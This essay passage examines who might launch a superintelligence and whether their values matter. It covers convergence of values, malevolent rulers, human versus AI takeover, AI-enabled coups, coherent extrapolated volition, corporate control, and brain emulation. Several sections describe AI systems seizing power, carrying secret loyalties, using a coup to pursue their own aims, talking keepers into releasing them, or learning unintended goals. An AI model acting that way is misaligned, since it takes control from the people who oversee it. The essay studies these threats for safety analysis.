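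Yudkowsky and Soares also give builders no credit for being careful, which is harder to accept. If A and B wanted exactly the same future, but A's caution gave it a 20% chance of success and B's haste only 5%, A's launch would be worth four times as much. To defend their view, they have to argue that today's methods are so poor that caution makes almost no difference. A review in Lawfare objects that the difficulty of alignment is still an open question, which the book doesn't settle. The table also implies that the more confident optimists are that alignment will work, the more they should worry about who will be using it.

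### Would every ruler come to want the same things?

Even if direction succeeded, A and B might end up ruling in much the same way. A superintelligent adviser could correct their factual mistakes and show them arguments they had never considered, and perhaps anyone who thought hard enough would reach the same moral conclusions. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future.

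MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with different values would want the same future. People with very different outlooks agree today about the value of health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would be a disaster to someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's desires. Similarly, two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

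Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when, under pressure from the United States government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A launcher at the head of a singleton would face no such pressure and could keep an eccentric view forever.

Past moral progress isn't much of a guide either. We judge it by modern values, so it's unsurprising that history seems to lead up to them. Much of it also happened because people who had been wronged protested, went on strike and persuaded others. People kill around 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of those things. A ruler could also design digital minds that never complained about servitude and perhaps even enjoyed it.

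A ruler would have to want the superintelligent adviser's advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and they ask how to act on it but seldom whether it is wrong. A ruler might also hear the adviser's argument and remain unmoved. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

These examples reflect a dilemma about the nature of ethics. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so remote from what people want that a ruler would ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would reach the same conclusion. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could want incompatible futures, because they disagreed about which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of brain or computer should have them.

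This is a convincing argument that rulers wouldn't all arrive at one ideal. But MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard, since they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible. Reflection could fall well short of that standard and still make the launcher's identity matter less. For instance, if B's worst policies rested on a false belief about some ethnic group and B was willing to be corrected, the value of B's rule might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Having A instead would then be worth 0.4*q*, a third less than before.

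### Bargains and leftovers

People who never agree may still do well by trading. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example, most people want a comfortable world of a familiar kind, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups could share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create people who have both. Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for rival purposes. Two believers who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

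MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is the most likely route to a very good future. But a launcher with a decisive advantage doesn't need to compromise, because it can take anything others have. They also list concentrated power among the main obstacles, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to accept those values. A single ruler picked at random would have a 0.1% chance of being such a person. A random group of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one, and a group of 10,000 would have an almost 100% chance.

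Sharing power creates a risk of extortion. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care make concessions. If suffering counts for more than happiness, a few threats carried out on a large scale could outweigh all the good achieved through trade. A sole ruler would have no rivals to threaten, but might still be cruel for other reasons.

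The last reason to think motives matter less is how much a launcher might control. A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars. A ruler who kept 99.9% of them could still give the eight billion people now alive 100 million stars, or about one for every 80 people. If those stars were like the Sun, each person's share would put out more than 200 billion times as much energy as the whole world uses today. On this view, even a very selfish launcher could make everyone else extremely rich while giving up almost nothing.

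Leaving ordinary people comfortable would take very little generosity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, only 6% of that income. The two researchers use this figure to show that great wealth doesn't turn people into altruists. Yet 6% is sixty times the 0.1% in the example, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who just hopes that ordinary people will be left comfortable, though not for anyone who hopes that most of the universe will go to good purposes.

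Billionaires who give money away have reputations to protect and governments that tax them, but a singleton's ruler would have neither. A ruler might also have an unlimited appetite for, say, shrines, blissful copies of himself, or galaxies as collector's items, and would then begrudge every star he gave away. Even with one star for every 80 of them, the other people would have no vote. They would keep their property only as long as the ruler let them, and they couldn't influence what happened around the other 99.9% of the stars, where he might be creating minds that suffered.

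MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Judging by these personal estimates, he seems to think that convergence, trade and generosity would help a good deal, but that the outcome would still depend heavily on whose motives prevailed.

### The kind of person who takes over

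So far A and B could be anyone, but people who seize power are not a random sample. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with people who score very high on at least some of the four traits psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness combined with boldness and impulsiveness), and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Hitler had the deaths of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture.

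Such people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because Machiavellians and narcissists tend to crave power and may be good at getting it. If 1% of people were malevolent in this sense and were ten times as likely as others to try to seize power, they would make up about 9% of those who tried. If they were a hundred times as likely, they would make up about half.

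Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of this evidence is weak. Historians may notice signs of cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and extreme ideologies and political instability may explain the worst atrocities better than anyone's personality does. Against this, they point to people who held power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain. It would also be hard to keep malevolent people away from an AI project by testing for these traits, because the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide them and psychologists have mostly studied those who got caught.

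The earlier arithmetic changes if B is a sadist whose rule would be worse than an empty universe, with a value of −1. Having A launch instead of B is then worth 1.9*q*, and better alignment makes a launch by B worse. B's launch has an expected value of −0.5 if direction succeeds half the time, and −0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. Althaus and Baumann add that people with dark traits take more risks and might skip safety precautions, which in this case could reduce the expected harm by making direction less likely to succeed.

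Power may also change whoever holds it. Lord Acton said that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but this is hard to confirm from history because many dictators posed as selfless visionaries on the way up. Robert Mugabe came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980 preaching reconciliation, and within three years his troops were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. He may have changed, or he may have stopped pretending. Choosing the launcher carefully would help if power attracts bad people, but it would help much less if power makes people bad, especially for someone who would rule for thousands of years among machines that never disagreed.

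MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people who believe all this should not conclude that the only safe launcher is themselves. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still hold only a ten-millionth, and could probably do more good by improving the prospects of a future shared with others. The calculation is different for the head of a leading AI company, who starts with far more than a billionth.

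### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, who worked on the software models, questions most people's assumption that a future run by a human, even a bad one, would be better than a future run by a machine. He expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does, because developers reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind, whereas evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. He adds that developers can watch AI systems far more closely than a parent can watch a child.

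But the relevant comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually take over. Davidson thinks AI values are much harder to predict than human ones, and this can make the AI systems that take over worse than the people who do, even if AI systems are better on average. Suppose that on some scale of goodness human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and any person or AI below −2 seizes power. About 16% of AI systems would then seize power, compared with 2% of people, and those AI systems would average −3.6, against −2.4 for the people.

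Davidson doesn't think this picture is quite right, because willingness to seize power doesn't depend mainly on having bad goals. An AI with excellent goals might take over to achieve them if its makers had failed to teach it to respect laws and accept correction. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that this training had failed, but weaker evidence that the AI wanted something terrible. He also thinks an AI would be less likely than a human to be sadistic or vengeful, or to make an enormous blunder. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

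Davidson himself raises the best objection, which is that developers increasingly train AI on long tasks in automated environments that reward finishing the work and have little to do with kindness. A system shaped mostly by that kind of training might fill the future with well-organised projects of no value to anyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought Davidson might be right if training had stayed as it was in the early 2020s, but not once developers relied heavily on rewards for results. Another pointed out that systems trained by trial and error often learn a different goal from the intended one. In a well-known case, a program meant to recognise tumours had learned to recognise the rulers that doctors place next to them.

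The readers disagreed most about extinction. One argued that hardly any human wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want beyond food and shelter, from love to being feared, involves other people. Another replied that past conquerors needed subjects and allies, but a conqueror who could replace them with funnier, friendlier and more attractive AI companions might not bother to keep people alive. The first reader answered that a tyranny with living subjects might still change for the better someday, while extinction is final. That reply is weaker if the tyranny is permanent, as the analyses of lock-in suggest it could be.

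Nobody has data on either kind of takeover, and changing a few assumptions reverses the result. But the comparison undermines the idea that keeping a human in charge is enough to make an intelligence explosion safe.

### How a small group could do it

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that advanced AI could let a would-be ruler seize power without many people's cooperation, even in established democracies. A head of state or a company could staff an army or a bureaucracy with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government later came to depend on. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and giving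 several parties access to the strongest models so that they can check each other.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it, because those people might give them away. So if the AI had aims of its own, the coup would be its best opportunity to pursue them. The *q* in the earlier sums is therefore probably lower for people who launch in secret than for people who launch in the open, and some plotters who expect to rule the world would instead be handing it to the AI.

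### Making the launcher matter less

Yudkowsky argues that launchers shouldn't put their own values into the machine at all. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that the "good guys" do not write an AI that values whatever the programmers favour, such as libertarianism or socialism. He instead proposes "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agreed.

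Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would take that into account. CEV extends this reasoning to questions Fred has never thought about, and then to everybody at once. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, and stopping something should take much less agreement than making it happen.

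Yudkowsky and others develop the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* by asking what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If the Greeks had programmed in their own values, the future might have been full of glorious deaths in battle. A procedure that let people learn and reconsider would have protected later generations from that mistake, and might protect our descendants from a similar one. People might also find it easier to agree on a procedure than on particular values. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment, as long as they agree before seeing the result.

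Several of the difficulties make the launcher's values matter again. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count. A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that giving everyone now alive equal weight is only one option, and that it would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The builders also have to decide whether to look at the result before they switch the machine on. If they look, they will be tempted to change whatever they dislike, as the Greeks would have been on finding no glorious deaths, but without looking they may miss a fatal error. One suggestion is to let a single person look and answer only yes or no.

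The rule for combining wishes can also fail badly. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one proposal, in which the parties bargain knowing that a randomly chosen person will become dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the other 99% value that hell at −100 and the future any other dictator would choose at 1, the expected value of failed talks for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% everything in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023 and wrote that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

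If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about how far people's considered wishes would diverge, a CEV machine would have few shared wishes to act on. It might prevent extinction and leave most other choices open. For most people that would still be far better than life under B. But Arbital's contributors think CEV is much too difficult for the first superintelligence, and suggest using it for a second one, after a more limited machine has dealt with the immediate danger. Nobody could then force whoever controlled the first machine to keep a promise to launch the second.

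Bostrom's "common good principle" is less demanding. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an instalment of Katja Grace's reading group, it holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom wanted people to adopt it early, while nobody knew who would win. One member of the group predicted that everybody would support it until somebody got ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that an aligned superintelligence may solve many problems later, but that agreements to share power have to be made before anyone wins, because afterwards the winner has no reason to sign.

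A joint project could make such a principle harder to abandon. If the main competitors built superintelligence together, they would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and none of them would be the sole launcher. Bostrom thought an international project might need extraordinary security, perhaps including almost complete isolation from the outside world. A software developer in Grace's group thought it would run late and over budget, like other large international projects, and suggested that one small team write the code while teams from other countries inspected it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that a secretive joint project makes less sense if progress is slow and incremental. A joint project would also concentrate the work in one place, so a faction that captured it would have no competitors left.

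### Who would be deciding now

For now, the choice belongs to the people who run a few companies. When Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, it described a share structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's report on the filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune adds that the founders lose this control once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

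Other companies are no more democratic. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, under a reorganisation completed in October 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI company. Roughly two dozen people therefore have formal control of these five companies, about the size of the group that had a 2.5% chance of including somebody with one-in-a-thousand values. Governments could overrule them, and might well do so if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, as Shulman expected. Control would then pass from company founders to a president or a party leadership.

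A company's staff can also overrule the people who formally control it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had this power because the company couldn't build anything without them. A company that had fully automated its research with AI could ignore such a threat.

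## Scenario analyses: an explosion that starts from one human mind compared with one that starts from AI

A person who started an intelligence explosion as an uploaded mind would need even less help from others than the head of a fully automated AI company, because copies of that person could do the work and there would be no separate AI to align. Whether this would make the explosion safer for everyone else depends on whose mind was uploaded and how much of that person would remain after the enhancement needed to reach superintelligence. Nobody has emulated even a mouse brain, so people on both sides argue from hypothetical scenarios.

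### The case for a human start

Salamon and Shulman make the case for emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk that Salamon gave for them both. They argue that an intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals, and most large rearrangements would kill people. Values differ starkly even among animals, and the range of possible values is much wider, so anyone who designs a powerful AI from scratch has to hit a very small target. A copied person already cares about roughly the things people care about. Salamon granted that this has downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of soldiers marching.

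Their other main argument is that emulations could give the leader of an arms race more time to work on safety. If the leader reached emulation four years ahead of its rivals, the lead the United States had with the atomic bomb, and had enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, it would gain 4,000 years of thinking time. It could spend that time on safety measures before building anything more powerful. Emulations might also find AI experiments easier to keep track of, because the emulations would speed up whenever computers did. Yudkowsky has a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, and Salamon thought it would stop applying to emulations.

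But those 4,000 years would consist only of thinking. Computers would still take as long to train and test an AI, and safety research now involves a lot of training and testing. If thinking takes up 99% of research time and waiting for computers takes up 1%, thinking a thousand times faster would fit about 364 years' worth of research into four years. If each takes up half the time, it would fit about eight years' worth into four.

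The thousandfold speed would also be hard to achieve in hardware. A detailed emulation might update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At a thousand times human speed, thousands of chips would have to finish each update and exchange their results within 100 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. With the chips of 2026, about five times human speed looks more realistic. At that speed, a four-year lead would allow 20 years of thought, and the four-month leads now typical among AI companies would allow 20 months. Special-purpose chips or a simpler model of the neuron could raise these numbers considerably.

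No one knows what a person would be like after even a few centuries of this work. Salamon pointed out that a project could reset its workers to copies saved when they were most productive, as Finnveden and colleagues also suggest. It could also test the same person repeatedly from the same starting point, then place copies in narrow roles where their behaviour was predictable. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison where inmates never know when a guard is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

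Resetting also has a practical drawback, because a reset copy forgets what it has learned. If each copy works for six months and spends the first month reading its predecessors' notes, the project loses a sixth of its time. But a problem that takes a person three years to understand might never get solved unless the project lets copies run longer and accepts that they may change.

### Ambition, loyalty and who gets left out

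*Superintelligence 27*, another instalment of Katja Grace's reading group, summarises Bostrom's doubts about starting from a human mind. People are often not very nice, so he isn't sure that human nature is a good template. One reader suggested emulating elephants because they are intelligent, eat plants and don't make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, raised the possibility at a 2019 workshop on emulation that a single bad actor might upload and become "a hegemonic god, of sorts". An uploaded person would keep their vanity, old grudges and fear of death, whereas an AI would have these only if its training produced them. Even without them, an AI might seize power because power is useful for almost any goal.

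If alignment often fails, a sadist who relies on AI does less harm on average, because the AI may not share the sadist's goals. An uploaded sadist would not have to align an AI, but enhancement might corrupt the sadism along with everything else. Value drift is bad only if the starting values were better than their replacements.

Uploading could change a decent person's priorities even without enhancement. Chalmers expects an emulation to keep the original's basic values but apply them in new circumstances. An uploaded person who values self-preservation, for instance, may care more about the interests of emulations than people with bodies do. He thinks the difference would grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted a copy's values after setting it up.

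The two scenarios differ in who would be excluded. A misaligned AI would shut out everyone, including its makers, while an obedient one would shut out whomever its owners chose. An upload probably has family, friends and a country, and might look after them first. Its existence would also show that uploading works, so other people could in principle follow, whereas building an AI doesn't by itself give anyone a way to join it. Hardly anyone could afford to upload at first, though. With 2026 chips, running one detailed emulation might cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million a year. If whoever started the explosion wanted to stay ahead, they might not need to forbid uploading for quite a while.

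Some would dispute that human values are the ones to preserve. Chalmers thinks humans have good self-interested reasons to favour emulation, but that the moral comparison could go either way if people could instead create an objectively better species. He also considers Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a moral one, and it would hardly matter whether the first mind was human. Chalmers leans towards Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could want anything. If Hume was right, the starting values matter a great deal, provided they last.

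### Breeding a better upload

Running a copied brain faster doesn't directly change its values. Making it smarter is harder, because a brain isn't built to be improved one part at a time. Salamon compared it to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one thing disturbs everything else. But brains improved through evolution without anyone understanding them, and an upload could improve itself the same way much faster. It would make many copies of itself, alter each one at random, test them, keep the best and repeat. This search is probably the easiest way for a single upload to start an intelligence explosion, but it may also be the most likely to ruin the values that made starting from a human attractive.

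The tests select only for intelligence, so the copies' values can drift. Suppose, for illustration, that each round produces 1,000 altered copies, and that a typical alteration also shifts a copy's values by one unit in some direction. If the shifts are unrelated to test scores, they partly cancel out, and after 100 rounds the values have moved by about 10 units, the square root of 100. Now suppose callous copies do slightly better, perhaps because the fate of the discarded copies doesn't distract them. The best of 1,000 copies typically scores 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between callousness and score is only 0.1, too weak for the experimenters to notice, each round adds 0.32 units of callousness. After 100 rounds that adds up to 32 units, about three times the drift from chance alone.

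They could also test the copies' values and discard any copy that seemed less kind than the original. That would help catch crude changes. But psychologists have no test of kindness that a clever subject can't fake, and the copies become more intelligent with each round.

A patient project would leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to work out how to make the next round safer. The upload might eventually understand itself well enough to improve further without losing any more of its values, and the drift up to then might be tolerable. Or the project could stop early, with minds only somewhat smarter than any living person, and have them design a safe AI from scratch. Neither plan works if a rival is running the same search without pauses. The technology would therefore be safer under a monopoly or strict regulation than if it were freely available, although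 a monopoly is at odds with the aim of avoiding a lone ruler.

There may be more time to react than the word "explosion" suggests, because nobody can judge a mind's intelligence much faster than the mind can work on hard problems. If a fair test takes a month of the copy's own experience, then at five times human speed each round of testing takes six days, and 100 rounds take about 20 months. At a thousand times human speed, 100 rounds would take three days, but emulations running at the same speed could watch the process for what would feel to them like eight years.

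### Who would volunteer

Early scanning methods will probably destroy the brain, and the first copies may not work, so the people who volunteer are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk. An upload that then runs an evolutionary search on itself has to create many damaged versions of its own mind, since most random changes to a brain make it worse. Anyone horrified by that won't begin. Both steps therefore make it more likely that the minds that set off an explosion are reckless.

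The effect could be large. Suppose 10% of candidates are reckless and reckless people are five times as likely as others to agree to each step. They would make up 36% of those scanned and 74% of those who went on to breed better versions of themselves.

A project with plenty of applicants could screen them for caution, but only from among people who had already volunteered. Emulating brains preserved after death would avoid selecting for willingness to take risks, since those people took no extra risk by agreeing, although people who arrange to have their brains frozen aren't typical either. There may also be a small selection effect toward caution, because many people who are now keen on uploading also worry about AI safety, and they may still do so when the technology exists.

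### Partly good and much worse than nothing

Many writers have expected an AI designed from scratch to bring either a near-perfect future or extinction. If the designers give it the right goals, it achieves them superbly, and if they fail, nothing people care about survives. An enhanced upload starts with human values and loses some of them along the way, which makes in-between outcomes much more likely. It also keeps the human capacity for malice, which makes outcomes worse than extinction somewhat more likely.

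The following chances are invented, to show how such a comparison can turn out.

| Outcome | Value | AI from nothing | Enhanced upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best possible future | 0.9 | 40% | 15% |
| Human values, partly corrupted | 0.4 | 0% | 60% |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Worse than nothing | −1 | 0% | 5% |
| Expected value | | 0.36 | 0.325 |

On these figures the two have nearly the same expected value, though the upload has a 75% chance of leaving something of value and the AI only 40%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction should prefer the upload, but not someone who thinks a universe run by a sadist would be ten times as bad as the best future is good, because scoring that outcome −10 instead of −1 lowers the upload's expected value to −0.125.

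The contrast between the two starts was sharper when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Today's systems learn from human writing and from human judgements of their answers, and they too could end up with values that are partly right. Davidson's suggestion that an AI might live up to human standards better than most people do would have made little sense for an AI with hand-written goals. So an explosion that starts from AI could also lead to a middling future, and the special danger of malice may be the larger of the remaining differences.

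### How well anyone could understand the mind in question

Our long experience with people is the best reason to think an emulation would be easier to predict than an AI. But that experience is of people in ordinary surroundings, and nobody has known a person who ran at five times normal speed among hundreds of copies of himself. *Superintelligence 27* adds that we would know much less about how modified emulations behave, and that engineers can at least design an AI to be understood. In practice, they mostly train AI systems without understanding the result, so we would lack an explanation of how either kind of mind works. Engineers can, however, test AI systems by the thousand before anything depends on them, without first having to copy a person's mind.

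According to *Superintelligence 27*, copying somebody's values might also take greater accuracy than copying their skills. An employer could then have an emulation that did an engineer's work competently but lacked the engineer's conscience, and might not find out for a while. At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped set up several organisations concerned with AI risk, described an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He wondered whether giving up part of one's humanity might bring some other advantage. If it did, competitors would be tempted to do so, and an explosion could start from the least human emulations.

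Some precautions that make sense for an AI don't work for a person. Chalmers recommends raising the first AI systems in a virtual world and telling them as little as possible about ours, since a mind that knows human psychology will find a way to talk its keepers into letting it out. An emulated adult already knows human psychology. Chalmers also suggests building early AI systems to strongly dislike creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation before the next one. A project could ask an emulated person to adopt that dislike, or alter the person's brain to produce it, but the alteration would make the mind somewhat less familiar, and familiarity was the reason for using a human.

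If something goes wrong, it's also harder to switch off a person. Chalmers calls shutting down a virtual world of conscious AI systems "a form of genocide" and proposes slowing it down instead. Slowing down would also suit an emulation, which most people would more readily accept as conscious. That may be a moral advantage of emulation, but it would make a dangerous upload harder to contain, especially if relatives wanted him back.

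### Fast computers and stolen ones

Bostrom also examines the hope that emulations would bring a slower explosion, since they might use hardware less efficiently than AI and might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. He isn't convinced, and Grace thinks there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. For example, a copied brain that lacks one crucial process may be unable to think at all, so the last discovery could suddenly turn years of apparent failure into a working mind. A slower change would give people more time to control it, but it would also make a multipolar world more likely, which Bostrom considers a disadvantage.

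*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger depends on the order of the research. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came soon, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If computing power doubled every two years while neuroscientists looked for some missing piece, a 20-year delay would mean about a thousand times as many emulations, or a thousand times the speed, on the day they found it. The same reasoning applies to AI.

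They are less sure of their suggestion that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them. If many scans were already available, the first emulations would be a large group of different people, which would make it harder for any one of them to get far ahead. This seems a promising way to prevent one mind from starting the explosion alone, as long as somebody is willing to pay for enough computers to run all the scans and doesn't use them to run many copies of the best one instead.

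Eckersley and Sandberg's most distinctive point is that the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. Emulations run on processors, so anyone who steals processing time can run more workers or soldiers. If a skilled hacker is uploaded and breaks into a data centre, copies of the hacker can run there and break into others. The copies would multiply much as Shulman's researchers improve their own efficiency, but by taking computing power from other people. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers usually won.

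The balance between attack and defence also affects whether emulation technology should be public. Open research makes emulation safer if computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommend open science and free software. That conflicts with the advice to keep evolutionary search under a monopoly. Openness makes it less likely that one person can get far ahead of everyone else, but it also lets the most careless person with enough hardware determine how fast the work proceeds. Sharing emulation technology while tightly policing large computers might avoid both dangers, but only if nobody could take control of the police.

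### Two transitions instead of one

The scenarios so far assume that the upload itself undergoes the intelligence explosion. Emulations might instead stay roughly human and build an AI that undergoes one. Salamon argued that a world of emulations wouldn't be stable, since if human researchers can design an AI, emulated ones can design it faster. She listed four states from which the world would not return: extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She thought emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome.

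Bostrom (2014) is more doubtful, because emulation would add a dangerous transition without removing the transition to AI. *Superintelligence 27* gives his reasons for expecting the second transition to be safer after emulation than if AI came first. The new AI would be less disruptive in a world that already had many fast minds. The gap between the AI and its controllers would be smaller, which should make control easier, especially if the emulations were smarter than people. Emulation would also lengthen the lead of the first group to achieve it, which might let that group develop AI with little interference from others.

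These advantages have to outweigh the danger of emulation itself. Suppose going directly to AI carries a 30% risk of disaster, while emulation carries a 15% risk and the later move to AI carries a 20% risk if the world survives the first stage. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the total risk is 32%, slightly higher than the direct route's even though each stage is safer. Emulation is the better choice only if the risk of the later move to AI is below 1 − 0.70/0.85, or about 17.6%.

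The same calculation gives the following limits for other values of the first risk, again compared with a direct risk of 30%.

| Risk from emulation | Second risk must be below | Required cut from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 26% |
| 15% | 17.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 58% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 78% |

If emulation is nearly harmless, almost any help with AI makes it worthwhile, but the emulations have to be superb at making AI safe if emulation is nearly as dangerous as AI. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the danger of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined danger of both transitions is unclear. He thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that ordinary humans will ever learn to control AI, and for those who expect the two technologies to arrive close together anyway.

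The second risk would depend heavily on who controlled the emulations. A single project with no rivals could spend Salamon and Shulman's 20 or 4,000 years on the problem, or decide never to build the AI. Competing groups of emulations might rush to build it within weeks. By this arithmetic, emulation therefore looks best when one group has already won, which is also the worst case for everyone else's political voice. Salamon warned that a single clan of copies could take over by hacking or by economic means, and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes pressures that would make such clans ready to sacrifice their own members. A single percentage for "disaster" that covers both extinction and rule by a clan hides this trade-off, and some people would gladly accept a higher chance of clan rule for a lower chance of extinction.

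A transcending upload would escape the double risk, since it would become the superintelligence instead of building one. But any drift or malice that evolutionary search might produce would then be in the mind that ruled the world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the Carboncopies workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop a self-improving AI, and that engineered systems should do better. He is probably right about the enhancement stage. Having a person supervise an explosion is more reassuring than turning a person into the superintelligence, though a supervisor can also be overtaken. Tallinn doubted that emulation would let people keep up with AI, and compared it to trying to help horses stay competitive with cars.

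### Would the research produce the wrong thing?

Chalmers's maxims for surviving an intelligence explosion begin with "Human-based AI first (if possible)", and if that isn't possible, the next is to give AI human-friendly values. Even in 2010 he thought other kinds of AI might well arrive first, and that deterring research on them was probably unrealistic. AI has since moved far ahead of emulation. Anyone who wants emulation first would now have to speed it up enormously or get governments to halt AI while it caught up, and would also have to be sure the research led to emulation and not something else.

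Work on emulation could instead lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Bostrom thinks this would probably be a bad outcome. Such an AI could be as tangled as a brain, and so as hard to inspect, but it would not start with a human's values. Salamon said that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and the computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She guessed that the neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra funding might help most there. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and in her argument she was least sure about whether emulation could be made to arrive first.

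Sandberg and Koene were less worried at the workshop. If scientists can copy a brain without learning how it produces thought, the project might reveal little that AI researchers could use.

Critics of emulation research have recently argued that this kind of copying without understanding is unrealistic. Before scientists can emulate a whole human brain, they will have good models of one type of cell, then of a patch of cortex, then of a mouse. Any method that can copy a whole brain will be able to copy part of one earlier, and AI companies could enlarge that part, train it and combine it with their existing systems. The companies need only something that works, whereas the emulation project needs something that remains a particular person. Research that solves a twentieth of the problem, or even nineteen-twentieths, could therefore do harm that only complete success would make up for.

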